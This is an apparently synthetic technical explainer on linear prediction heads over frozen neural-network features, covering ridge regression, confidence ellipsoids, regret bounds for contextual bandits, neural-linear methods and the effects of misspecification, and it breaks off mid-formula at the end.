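# Linear models on frozen neural features and the guarantees they can carry

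## What is a linear model on frozen neural features?

A linear model on frozen neural features is a prediction method in which a neural network supplies a description of the input and a weighted sum turns that description into an answer. Most networks that output a number already have this form. All layers but the last turn an input x, such as a photograph or a customer record, into a vector of d numbers. The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The first part is the feature map, written φ. The weights of the second part, written θ, are the linear head, and the prediction is

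θᵀφ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x).

Freezing the features means keeping the weights inside φ fixed while fitting and using θ. The prediction can still depend on x in complicated ways, because φ is nonlinear. But it is linear in θ, and statistics has exact tools for fitting linear models and for working out how far off a fit may be. The hope is to use those tools on problems that only a neural network can handle.

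### A reward model and a transition model

Suppose an editor wants to predict how many minutes a reader will spend on an article. A previously trained network turns each pair of reader and article into two features. The network gives (1, 0) for sports news paired with a sports fan and (0, 1) for a long political essay paired with a subscriber. The editor has nine records of the first kind of pair, with an average reading time of two minutes, and none of the second.

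Ordinary least squares would choose the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors, but these nine records leave θ₂ completely open. Ridge regression fixes this by adding a penalty λ‖θ‖², which pulls the weights toward zero unless the data pull them elsewhere. With the past feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and the past outcomes in a vector y, the solution is

θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy.

With λ = 1 this gives θ̂₁ = 18/10 = 1.8 and θ̂₂ = 0. The same matrix also gives a measure of uncertainty at any input, φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x), which is 0.1 for the sports case and 1 for the essay. The prediction of zero for the essay is only the penalty's default, and the high uncertainty there is a reason not to trust it.

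A confidence set makes that warning precise. It is a set of values of θ, computed from the data by a procedure whose output contains the true θ with a stated probability, say 95%. For a linear model, the set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, short in the directions the data cover and long in the others. The confidence width at an input is the range of predictions the set allows there.

The same construction works for a model of how the world moves. In a transition model the output is the next state of a system, and the head is a matrix W:

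next state = Wφ(state, action) + noise.

For example, suppose the state of a motorised cart on a track is its position and velocity, and the action is a motor command. The features φ are the position, the velocity and the force the wheels deliver. Because the wheels slip, that force is a nonlinear function of the command, which the network has learned. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the next position is the position plus 0.1 times the velocity, and the next velocity is the velocity plus a constant w times the force. W then has two rows and three columns, and each row is fitted by a separate ridge regression.

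Suppose the best estimate of w from the data is 0.10, but any value from 0.06 to 0.14 is plausible. A planner that has to stop the cart before the end of the track can test each braking plan on every plausible W and judge it by the worst result. At w = 0.06 the cart needs about two thirds more track than the best estimate implies, so the planner brakes earlier. If the true W lies in the set, the real cart does at least as well as the worst calculated result, apart from the noise. The set of plausible parameters therefore gives a bound on the cart's behaviour, which is why people who care about safety constraints like such sets. The drawback is that the planner becomes more cautious, and a wide set can rule out every useful plan.

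### Choosing while learning

Error bars matter most when a learner's own choices decide which data it gets. The simplest such setting is the contextual bandit. In each round, a context arrives, the learner picks one of k actions, and it sees only that action's reward. Regret is the total expected reward the learner loses over all rounds compared with a player who always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

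A test problem in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) shows why this is hard. The context is a mushroom with 22 recorded attributes, which the learner can eat or leave. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of +5. Eating a poisonous one gives +5 half of the time and −35 otherwise, an average of −15. Leaving a mushroom gives 0. A learner that leaves every mushroom after some early bad luck never discovers its mistake, because leaving a mushroom gives no information about the reward for eating it. Checking the model's fit to the collected data would not reveal the mistake either.

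Two standard methods address this problem. Thompson sampling draws one θ at random from the distribution of plausible values and takes the best action under that θ, so it tries actions in proportion to their chance of being the best. Optimism scores each action by the highest reward that any θ in the confidence set allows, and takes the action with the highest score. Both methods favor actions with a large confidence width until the data narrow it. (Worst-case planning uses the same set but scores each action by the lowest reward it allows.) Neither method helps much if the set is wrong, because the learner gets stuck when the set is too narrow and keeps sampling actions it should have dropped when the set is too wide.

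### Why anyone splits the network

In *Neural Linear Bandits*, Zahavy and Mannor (2019) use the name "neural-linear" for methods that explore with a linear model on top of a network's last hidden layer. They note that linear models give accurate uncertainty estimates but need a lot of manual feature engineering, while deep networks learn features themselves, but their confidence sets may be too inaccurate for exploration.

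One attraction of these models is that they are simple to update. A new observation adds φφᵀ to a d × d matrix and the reward times φ to a vector, and the updated θ̂ and its uncertainty follow exactly, with no training run that might stop too early. Another is that they save computation, which was the original motive for *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015). Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as the training settings of a large model. It uses a fast model to predict the results of untested settings, with error bars, and chooses what to test next from the predictions and error bars. The fast model is usually a Gaussian process, which compares every past observation with every other, so its computation time grows with the cube of their number.

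Snoek and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of about 50 units each, in the ordinary way. They then threw away its output weights and put a Bayesian linear regression in their place, treating all earlier weights as known. With α for the prior precision of the head's weights, β for the precision of the noise and K = βΦᵀΦ + αI, the variance of a prediction is

φ(x)ᵀK⁻¹φ(x) + 1/β.

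The mean is the ridge prediction from above with λ = α/β, except that the method subtracts a quadratic first guess before the fit and adds it back afterwards. Computation time grows only linearly with the number of observations, and with the cube of d. The largest experiment tested about 2,500 settings of an image-captioning model in less than a week, running 300 to 800 tests in parallel. Fitting a Gaussian process to that many results would have required inverting a matrix with 2,500 rows, while this method needed one with about 50.

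The method seems to have lost little accuracy. On Branin, a standard test function whose minimum is 0.398, both it and a Gaussian process reached 0.398 after 200 evaluations. Two other scalable methods reached only 0.526 and 0.655. The idea of keeping uncertainty over only the last layer was older (Snoek and colleagues cite work from 2008 and 2010), but this version remained in use, and a later survey, *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), presents it as a scalable alternative to the Gaussian process.

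In the 2015 work, the quality of the regression's error bars depended on the network's features. When the network used rectified linear units, which can grow without bound, the error bars could become enormous and the search explored far too much. With the bounded tanh function, the same regression produced error bars that looked realistic.

The last attraction of linear models is that there are proofs bounding their regret in terms of d and the number of rounds, whatever the number of possible contexts. In *Neural Thompson Sampling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that such strong guarantees for Thompson sampling had been limited to relatively simple models, including linear ones. They proved a bound for a whole network, but it requires the width of the layers to grow as a high power of the number of rounds. Their experiments used much narrower layers, such as 100 units.

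### The 2018 comparison

Riquelme and colleagues tested how much the quality of uncertainty estimates matters when decisions depend on them. They ran Thompson sampling with many approximate Bayesian methods on eight bandits built from real data sets. All the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and each experiment ran 50 times with the contexts in a new order. Most methods had three versions: one with settings guessed beforehand, one tuned on the Mushroom problem, and one tuned on the Statlog problem.

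They also built a synthetic problem, the wheel, to make exploration necessary. Contexts are random points in a disc of radius 1. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0 within radius δ, but outside it one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. At δ = 0.95, fewer than one context in ten falls in the outer ring, so a learner that settles early on the safe action never discovers the high rewards there.

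The neural-linear method fits a separate Bayesian regression for each action, using the network's last hidden layer as features. The table gives some of the results, with regret scaled so that random play scores 100 and lower is better.

| Method | Mean rank | Statlog | Covertype | Census | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression on raw contexts | 13.9 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 10.7 |
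| Neural-linear, guessed settings | 22 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 55.3 | 11.4 |
| Neural-linear, tuned on Statlog | 17.4 | 0.5 | 27.6 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Network without uncertainty (greedy) | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 38.6 | 104.7 |
| Variational inference over all weights | 39.8 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 66.0 | 102.4 |

The regression with no network had the best mean rank in the study, although the study is often remembered as a win for the neural-linear method, which did best among the neural methods. With guessed settings, the neural-linear method clearly beat that regression on Statlog and Covertype, roughly tied with it on Mushroom and lost on the other five. On the wheel, a problem designed to need exploration, the two performed about equally, while the greedy network did worse than random play. The gain there came from having a usable uncertainty estimate, with no visible benefit from the learned features.

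Riquelme and colleagues also call the method easy to tune and robust to its settings. That is hard to accept fully, because the version that ranked best on real data had three times the untuned version's regret on the wheel (last column).

Their explanation for the pattern has held up better than any single ranking. Methods that learn the features and the uncertainty together converge slowly, so a bandit that uses them has to act on uncertainty estimates that haven't converged. To check this, the team applied variational inference to a purely linear model, where the answer it approximates has an exact formula. More training per step improved the approximation, but the exact formula always had lower regret. Learning the features separately from the uncertainty avoids the problem, because the regression is exact at every step for whatever features it gets. They said only that this separation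 "deserves further investigation", and noted that the exact uncertainty may still be wrong because the linear model is too simple.

### What the error bars take for granted

The guarantees assume that the features are fixed in advance, and neither of these early studies met that condition. Snoek and colleagues trained φ on the same observations they then used to fit the regression. Riquelme and colleagues trained the network further every 20 rounds and recomputed the features of all stored data each time. As Zahavy and Mannor point out, the representation changes with every optimization step, while the linear bandit on top treats it as constant.

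The guarantees also assume realizability, meaning that some θ on these features reproduces the true expected reward exactly. Without this assumption, there is no true θ for the confidence set to contain. Zahavy and Mannor call the assumption standard but "quite strong", and they doubt that it is realistic.

In practice, the guarantees also assume that new inputs resemble the data in feature space. Under exact realizability, an unfamiliar input would be harmless because it would get a wide interval. But a network learns its features from the inputs it has seen, and a linear head that fits those inputs well may fail on others. The confidence interval can be wide for an unfamiliar input only if φ maps it away from the familiar ones. If φ maps it onto them, a failure known as feature collapse, the interval is narrow and the prediction may be badly wrong.

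## What is guaranteed if the features are fixed and the linear model is true?

Suppose that the feature map is frozen and that some head θ* on its features gives the true expected outcome at every input. Each observation then has the form

y_s = θ*ᵀφ_s + η_s,

where φ_s is the feature vector of input number s and η_s is noise. Under these assumptions, a user can compute a confidence set for θ* that stays valid even while a learner uses it to choose the next action. The version in this section comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*.

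### The ellipsoid

After n observations with feature vectors of length at most 1, the set consists of every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β. Here θ̂ is the ridge estimate, and

V = λI + Σ φ_sφ_sᵀ,

β = σ√(d log(1 + n/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ·S.

The notation ‖a‖_V means √(aᵀVa), a length that counts more in directions where V is large. λ is the ridge penalty, d the number of features, σ the noise level, δ the accepted probability of failure, and S an upper bound on the length of θ*. Logarithms are natural. (This β is a radius and has nothing to do with the noise precision in the Bayesian regression above.)

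V is large in the directions the data cover, so the ellipsoid is short there. For an input with features φ, the set allows predictions from θ̂ᵀφ − β‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} to θ̂ᵀφ + β‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}, where ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} is the square root of the uncertainty measure from the reading-time example, which was 0.1 for the sports fan and 1 for the essay. β‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} is half the confidence width, and the numbers below are half-widths.

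The probability that θ* lies in the set after every round is at least 1 − δ. The formula does not include the number of possible inputs or the number of weights in φ.

### Why it holds for data the learner chose itself

When a learner uses yesterday's reading times to pick today's article, today's features depend on yesterday's noise. Textbook regression intervals don't account for this dependence. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier bandit papers that mishandled it, including Li and colleagues' 2010 work on recommending news articles.

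Their proof starts by splitting the error of the ridge estimate into two parts:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹θ*, with Z = Σ φ_sη_s.

The second part comes from the penalty, and its V norm is at most √λ·S, the last term of β. The first part is accumulated noise, which is harder to bound.

An imaginary gambler bets on the noise. He picks a direction x and starts with a capital of 1, and round s multiplies his capital by exp(xᵀφ_s·η_s − σ²(xᵀφ_s)²/2). The theorem requires sub-Gaussian noise, which means exactly that this factor averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The only condition on φ_s is that it is determined before η_s occurs, so it can depend in any way on earlier rounds.

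If the gambler stops as soon as his capital reaches 1/δ, his average capital at the end is still at most 1. The chance that he ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, however long he plays, so the guarantee covers all rounds at once. Earlier proofs bounded each round separately and added up the failure probabilities, which made the set larger.

One direction x can't detect every possible error, so the proof averages the gambler's capital over directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The average has a closed form,

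√(λᵈ/det V) · exp(‖Z‖²_{V⁻¹}/(2σ²)).

As long as this stays below 1/δ, ‖Z‖_{V⁻¹} is at most σ√(log(det V/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)). If the feature vectors have length at most 1, det V is at most (λ + n/d)ᵈ, and substituting this bound into the first gives the formula for β.

The radius therefore grows slowly with n. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) note in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, an earlier version of the same work, that the logarithm of the number of rounds cannot be removed from the worst-case bound, so some growth is unavoidable. But V also grows, and much faster than the radius in directions that keep receiving data.

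### How wide are the intervals?

Suppose there are n = 10,000 observations, with σ = 0.1, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. Their squared lengths add up to n, split equally among the d dimensions, so V = (1 + n/d)I and ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} = 1/√(1 + n/d) for every input.

For d = 16, n/d is 625 and log 626 is 6.44. The radius is

β = 0.1 × √(16 × 6.44 + 5.99) + 1 = 0.1 × 10.44 + 1 = 2.04,

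and the half-width is 2.04/√626 = 0.082. For d = 512, n/d is 19.5 and log 20.5 is 3.02, so

β = 0.1 × √(512 × 3.02 + 5.99) + 1 = 0.1 × 39.4 + 1 = 4.94,

and the half-width is 4.94/√20.5 = 1.09.

| Features d | Radius β | ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.04 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| 512 | 4.94 | 0.221 | 1.09 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee for 512 features is uninformative, because an interval of ±1.09 around any estimate in that range covers the whole range. Yet 512 is an ordinary size for a last hidden layer. The networks in the 2018 bandit comparison had 100 units, which gives ±0.31 here. Narrowing the interval for 512 features to the half-width for 16 features would take about 4.7 million observations, about 470 times as many as assumed here.

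The estimate may still be quite good even though the guarantee is empty. If someone had fixed all 10,000 inputs in advance and cared about only one new input, a standard 95% interval with 512 features would be about ±0.11, with 0.06 from noise and at most 0.05 from the penalty. The ellipsoid's interval is ten times wider because it covers every input at once and holds for any adaptive choice of data. A better proof could not remove this extra width in general, because under some adaptive ways of choosing inputs, the squared error at one fixed input is of order d in units of σ²‖φ‖²_{V⁻¹}.

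Better proofs have still helped a lot. Dani, Hayes and Kakade published a confidence ellipsoid for the same problem in 2008. Its radius, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues restate it, would give ±2.5 in this example even with 16 features. The smaller ellipsoid from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues improved performance by about an order of magnitude on a simulated bandit with two features, though the learner picked actions from the set in the same way.

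### From width to regret

An optimistic learner takes the action whose highest plausible reward is largest. If θ* is in the confidence set, the best action's true reward can't exceed the highest plausible reward of the action taken. The loss in one round is therefore at most the full confidence width of the chosen action, 2β‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}.

Wide choices can't go on for long, because each one adds data where data were missing. Adding an observation multiplies det V by 1 + ‖φ‖²_{V⁻¹}, with V taken before the update. Since det V is at most (λ + T/d)ᵈ after T rounds, the squared values of ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}, each capped at 1, add up to no more than 2d log(1 + T/(λd)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this bound on a sum of squares into a bound on the sum itself:

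regret ≤ β√(8Td log(1 + T/(λd))).

The root contributes √(dT) and β contributes another √d, so the regret grows like d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The derivation also requires λ ≥ 1 and expected rewards between −1 and 1.

With the numbers above and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 5,900 for 16 features and 55,000 for 512. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the loss over those rounds cannot exceed 10,000, and the bound for 512 features is again uninformative. The bound for 16 features becomes informative with more rounds. After a million, it is about 88,000, or 9% of the largest possible loss.

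Regret grows more slowly with d when each round offers only a few actions. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) prove regret of order √(Td) for K actions per round, with K entering only through logarithms, and show that no method can do better than √(Td) in that setting. Ignoring logarithms, this is about 23 times smaller than d√T at d = 512. With very rich action sets, such as all the corners of a d-dimensional cube, order d√T is the best possible.

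The learner needs comparatively little computation. It can keep the same optimistic θ until det V has grown by a constant factor, which happens only about log T times. In one experiment, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that this cut computation about 350-fold, with similar regret.

### Predicting a next state

In a transition model whose state has m coordinates, each row of W is a separate regression with its own ellipsoid. The ellipsoids share one matrix V and differ only in their centres and radii. Replacing δ by δ/m in each radius makes all m hold together with probability 1 − δ. This works even if the noise is correlated across coordinates, because the m failure probabilities still add up to at most δ.

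This raises the radius in the example only slightly, from 2.04 to 2.07, with 16 features and a state of 12 coordinates. The predicted next state then lies in a box with half-width 0.083 in each coordinate. A planner that needs a bound on the whole state vector must use the distance from the centre of the box to a corner, which is 0.083 × √12 = 0.29.

Data from a running system satisfy the theorem's timing condition because the features at each step are determined before that step's noise occurs. The previous step's noise affects those features only by changing the state they are computed from. The guarantee applies to one-step predictions from states the system reached.

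### What the user has to supply

The formula for β depends on a noise level, a norm bound S and a feature scale. The scale is easy to set, since a user can divide every feature vector by its length, or by the largest length a bounded network can produce. The user has to do this before choosing S, because features ten times smaller need weights ten times larger to give the same predictions.

When outcomes are bounded, their range gives a safe choice for the noise level σ. Mean-zero noise that stays in an interval of length 2σ is sub-Gaussian with level σ, so rewards between 0 and 1 allow σ = 0.5. That is five times the value in the example, and with 16 features it increases the half-width from 0.08 to 0.25. Choosing a smaller σ safely requires some further knowledge of the noise.

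The norm bound S is the hardest assumption to justify, because the data give no information about θ* in directions they don't cover. The half-width in those directions is β/√λ, which is always at least S, so the interval mostly reflects the user's own assumption. If S is too small, the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

The proof also requires each observation's features to be determined before that observation's noise occurs. As an extreme violation, suppose the true expected reward is 0 everywhere, the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and someone builds a single feature that equals the noise at each of the 10,000 recorded inputs. The ridge estimate is then 0.99, and the formula gives an interval of 0.99 ± 0.13 for a weight whose true value is 0. A network trained on the same outcomes as the head can violate the condition in a milder way.

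Splitting the data prevents the problem. The user trains the network on one part of the records, freezes it, and computes θ̂, V and β only from the other part. Given the first part, φ is a fixed function, so the features of each record in the second part depend on its input and not on its noise. The second part can still come from a learner that chooses adaptively. A network trained earlier on unrelated data meets the condition without a split.

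Splitting the data leaves a smaller n for the linear fit. If half of the 10,000 records are used to train the network, the half-width with 16 features rises from 0.08 to 0.11. The user also can't try several frozen networks on the second part and keep the one that looks best, unless the radius accounts for that choice. With 100 candidates, replacing δ by δ/100 is enough and raises the half-width only to about 0.115. All of this assumes that the linear model is true for the chosen network, since splitting doesn't remove any of the bias from misspecification.

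### Credible sets and confidence sets

A Bayesian last layer uses the same θ̂ and V but gives much narrower intervals than the ellipsoid. If the noise is Gaussian and a Gaussian prior gives each weight mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, the posterior for θ is Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹. The 95% credible interval for the expected outcome at one input is then θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96σ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}. In the example, this is ±0.008 for 16 features and ±0.04 for 512, which is about 10 and 25 times narrower, respectively.

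Part of the gap arises because the confidence ellipsoid covers all inputs together. But a 95% credible ellipsoid for the whole of θ is also smaller than the confidence ellipsoid, with a radius of 0.51 against 2.04 for 16 features. The rest of the gap arises because a confidence set has to reach its coverage for every θ* of length at most S. A credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability, so it contains θ* 95% of the time on average over values of θ* drawn from the prior, even when the data are chosen adaptively.

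The credible interval and the confidence set can disagree badly for a particular θ*. Suppose the true weight on the essay feature in the reading-time example is 1, with σ = 0.1, λ = 1 and still no data on essays. The credible interval for that weight is 0 ± 0.2, which excludes the true value because a weight of 1 is ten standard deviations from the prior mean. The confidence set includes at least 0 ± 1.

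Bayesian credible intervals and frequentist confidence intervals nearly agree when the inputs don't depend on earlier outcomes, the noise is Gaussian with the stated variance, and there is enough data in every direction to make the prior's influence negligible. The posterior then nearly matches the sampling distribution of θ̂, so a 95% credible interval covers the truth in close to 95% of repetitions. In a bandit, the inputs depend on earlier outcomes by design, so even an exactly computed posterior doesn't guarantee coverage.

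Thompson sampling draws from this posterior, and it can work well without such a guarantee. Proving regret bounds for it has often required artificially widening the posterior. *When and Why Randomised Exploration Works (in Linear Bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) proves regret of order d√T log T without this widening, provided the action set is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. Most of the contextual bandits above have a short list of separate actions, which does not meet this condition.

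### Do wide layers really have that many dimensions?

The example spread the features evenly, which is the worst case for the radius. In practice many units of a layer may carry nearly the same information. The matrix Σφφᵀ then has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Write its eigenvalues as s₁, s₂, …, s_d. The term that the proof produces is

log(det V/λᵈ) = Σ log(1 + s_i/λ),

and a direction with s_i far below λ adds almost nothing to it. The theorem allows the user to compute this number from the data and put it in β in place of d log(1 + n/(λd)), with no extra assumption.

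In *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) turn the log-determinant into an effective dimension. They study a whole network and note that a linear bound counting all its weights would be vacuous, so they use the neural tangent kernel, a similarity between inputs computed from the network's gradients. If H is the kernel matrix over all TK contexts, their effective dimension is log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ), and their regret bound grows like this number times √T.

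The same ratio applies to the n feature vectors of a frozen last layer, with n in place of TK. The table keeps d = 512 and the example's other settings, and varies only how fast the eigenvalues fall. The last column is β times the root-mean-square value of ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} over the data, so it describes inputs like those already seen.

| Eigenvalues of Σφφᵀ | log(det V/λᵈ) | Effective dimension | β | Typical half-width |
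|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,547 | 168 | 4.94 | 1.09 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 1,128 | 122 | 4.37 | 0.91 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 227 | 25 | 2.53 | 0.27 |
| Each half the previous one | 59 | 6 | 1.81 | 0.06 |

(The even layer scores 168 and not 512 because of the divisor, so the ratio is useful mainly for comparing layers.)

Fast decay can therefore keep the guarantee useful for a wide layer, but slow decay barely helps. Which case applies depends on the network, and a user with frozen features can check by computing the log-determinant. The result of Zhou and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it concerns the gradients of very wide networks, not last-layer activations.

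Even in the best row of the table, the intervals are narrow only for familiar inputs. For an input that points entirely along one of the nearly empty directions, the interval still has a half-width of about 1.8.

The norm bound can also offset part of the gain. In the last row, the tenth direction has a typical feature value of 1/32. If that direction shifts the reward by 0.1, its weight has to be 3.2, which exceeds the bound S = 1. Raising S to 3.2 increases the typical half-width from 0.06 to 0.14. The kernel bound has the same trade-off because it grows when the expected rewards depend on directions in which the kernel is weak. A low effective dimension helps most when the reward depends mainly on the few directions in which the features vary a lot.

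## How much is lost when the features cannot express the truth?

In practice, realizability almost always fails by some amount, and the misspecification ε measures that amount. Let f(x) be the true expected reward at input x. Then ε is the smallest number for which some head θ* satisfies

|f(x) − θ*ᵀφ(x)| ≤ ε at every input x.

This is usually called uniform misspecification, as in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023). It is a strict measure, because a network that is accurate to 0.01 on average can still have ε = 0.5 due to a few odd inputs. The examples below use ε = 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1. Fitting the head can multiply even this small error by about √d, and by more where data are scarce.

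### How fitting enlarges the error

Each observation now has an extra term Δ_s, the part of the reward that the head θ* misses:

y_s = θ*ᵀφ_s + Δ_s + η_s, with |Δ_s| ≤ ε.

The error of the ridge estimate gets a third part in addition to the noise and the penalty:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹θ* + V⁻¹ΣΔ_sφ_s.

The radius β covers the noise and the penalty as before. The new part shifts the prediction at an input with features φ by ΣΔ_s·φᵀV⁻¹φ_s, and three steps bound that shift:

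|ΣΔ_s·φᵀV⁻¹φ_s| ≤ ε Σ|φᵀV⁻¹φ_s| ≤ ε√n · √(Σ(φᵀV⁻¹φ_s)²) ≤ ε√n‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first step replaces every Δ_s by its worst value. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third holds because the sum of squares equals φᵀV⁻¹(Σφ_sφ_sᵀ)V⁻¹φ, and the middle matrix is V − λI, which is no larger than V.

A confidence set that allows for misspecification therefore needs the radius β + ε√n. The errors need to be kept together in one sum. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (2026) points out that bounding each Δ_sφ_s separately is valid but loose. With 10,000 evenly spread observations and 16 features, the separate bounds would add 4 to the radius, while the argument above adds 1.

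When the data are evenly spread, ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹} is about √(d/n), so the number of observations cancels and the shift is at most about ε√d. The table continues the earlier example (σ = 0.1, λ = S = 1, δ = 0.05) with ε = 0.01.

| Observations | Noise and penalty, d = 16 | Misspecification, d = 16 | Noise and penalty, d = 512 | Misspecification, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
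| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

More data shrink the statistical error toward zero and leave the misspecification term where it was. With 16 features, it is the larger of the two from about 46,000 observations on. (An interval for the true reward also needs another ±0.01, because the truth can differ from θ*ᵀφ by ε at the new input.)

A small example shows where √d comes from. Suppose each past input had exactly one of 16 features equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and every observed reward was 0.01 higher than the best head predicts. Each fitted weight is then 0.01 too high. A new input with all 16 features equal to 1/4 also has length 1, but its prediction is off by 16 × 1/4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is √16 times 0.01, because the errors in the 16 weights have the same sign and add up.

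### Where the data are thin

The factor can be far worse than √d if the data hardly vary in some direction. For example, a layer might have two features. In all past data the first was almost exactly 1, and the second was +0.01 or −0.01, equally often. The true expected reward equalled the second feature in those data, but it is 0 for a new input with features (0, 1). A head with both weights at zero is never off by more than 0.01.

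Ridge regression with λ = 1 nevertheless attributes the pattern to the second feature. Ignoring noise, it gives that feature a weight of 0.5 after 10,000 observations and 0.99 after a million, because the penalty matters less as data accumulate. After a million observations, the standard interval for the new input is 0.99 ± 0.16, but the true value is 0, so the additional data have made the estimate worse while narrowing the interval. If the second feature varies by only 1/√n in n observations, the error at the new input is ε√n/2, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε when n is large enough.

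A bandit algorithm can fail badly when its features cannot express the true rewards exactly. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a two-feature example for the optimistic learner of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. In the first half of the rounds, the learner has no choice of action and sees only feature vectors of size ε, whose rewards are off by ε in a misleading direction. In the second half, it can choose between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0. The fitted head's estimate for the better action is about −0.5, with a narrow confidence interval, so the learner takes the action worth 0 in every remaining round. This happens for any ε above zero if the first half is long enough.

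### Choosing the data well

A learner that picks its own data can avoid leaving any direction thinly covered. Lattimore and colleagues do this with a classical theorem on the design of experiments. Suppose the learner has a fixed list of k actions and spends a share ρ(a) of its observations on the action with feature vector a. Let G = Σρ(a)aaᵀ. The largest value of aᵀG⁻¹a over all actions measures how poorly the data cover the worst-covered action. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best shares make this value exactly d, whatever the features are. A near-optimal choice of shares keeps it below 2d and uses only about 4d log log d + 16 different actions.

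With such a design, ‖a‖²_{V⁻¹} is at most 2d/n for every action, so by the derivation above the shift is at most ε√(2d). If rewards have no noise, one observation of each action in the design is enough. The learner fits the head and takes the action with the highest prediction. It may overrate that action and underrate the best one, each by up to ε(1 + √(2d)), so it loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)). At ε = 0.01, 16 features require about 81 observations and give a loss of at most 0.13, while 512 features require about 3,765 observations and give a loss of at most 0.66. These figures do not depend on the number of actions.

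With noisy rewards, the learner works in phases:

1. It computes a near-optimal design for the actions still in play and takes each one in proportion to its share, for about m rounds in total.
2. It fits a head by least squares to the data of this phase only.
3. It drops every action whose predicted reward is more than 2√((4d/m) log(1/α)) below the highest prediction, where α = 1/(kn).
4. It doubles m and starts again.

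For noise of level 1 and expected rewards that differ by at most 1, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the expected regret over n rounds satisfies

regret ≤ C[√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n],

where C is a universal constant.

The proof first shows that, within a phase, each prediction differs from that of the best head by at most 2ε√d + √((4d/m) log(1/α)) with high probability. Any surviving action is therefore worse than the best surviving one by at most a few times this amount. Over the next phase, the noise term adds about m × √(d/m) = √(dm) to the regret, up to logarithms. Since m doubles with each phase, the last phase dominates and the total from noise is of order √(dn). The misspecification term adds about mε√d per phase, for a total of about nε√d.

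The extra log n arises because the dropping rule does not account for ε, so the learner may drop the best action. Some action within 2ε(1 + 2√d) of the best then survives, but the best remaining action can be dropped in the same way in each of the roughly log n phases. If the learner knows ε, it can prevent these losses by widening the threshold.

If we ignore C and the logarithms, the two terms are equal after 1/ε² rounds, regardless of d. For ε = 0.01, they are equal after 10,000 rounds, and after a million rounds the misspecification term is ten times as large as the other term.

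Elimination needs a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't suit contextual bandits. For those, Lattimore and colleagues repair the optimistic learner by adding ε Σ|φᵀV⁻¹φ_s|, the first bound in the derivation above, to each action's score. The regret is then of order d√n log n + εn√(d log n). This repair requires knowing ε, but *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) reports that a later method achieves a similar bound on expected regret when ε is unknown.

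### A needle in a haystack

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that even a better learner can't, in general, avoid the √d and get within about ε of the best action. They hid a single reward at the end of one path through a long tree of decisions. The same idea works for a single choice among k actions, where one action has reward 1 and all others have reward 0.

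The features are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, meaning that the inner product of any two different ones is between −ε and ε. In d dimensions, a set of k such vectors exists whenever d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε², and drawing vectors at random has a fair chance of producing one. If θ* is the feature vector of the rewarded action, the prediction is exactly 1 for that action and within ε of 0 for every other, so the misspecification is at most ε.

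But these vectors can be drawn without knowing which action gives the reward, and they would fit equally well if another action did, so they carry no information about where the reward is. The learner can only try actions one at a time, which takes (k + 1)/2 attempts on average.

Making the reward smaller lets the construction work with fewer features. In this form, Lattimore and colleagues show that for some feature sets, any learner that guarantees a loss below δ needs at least

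½ exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

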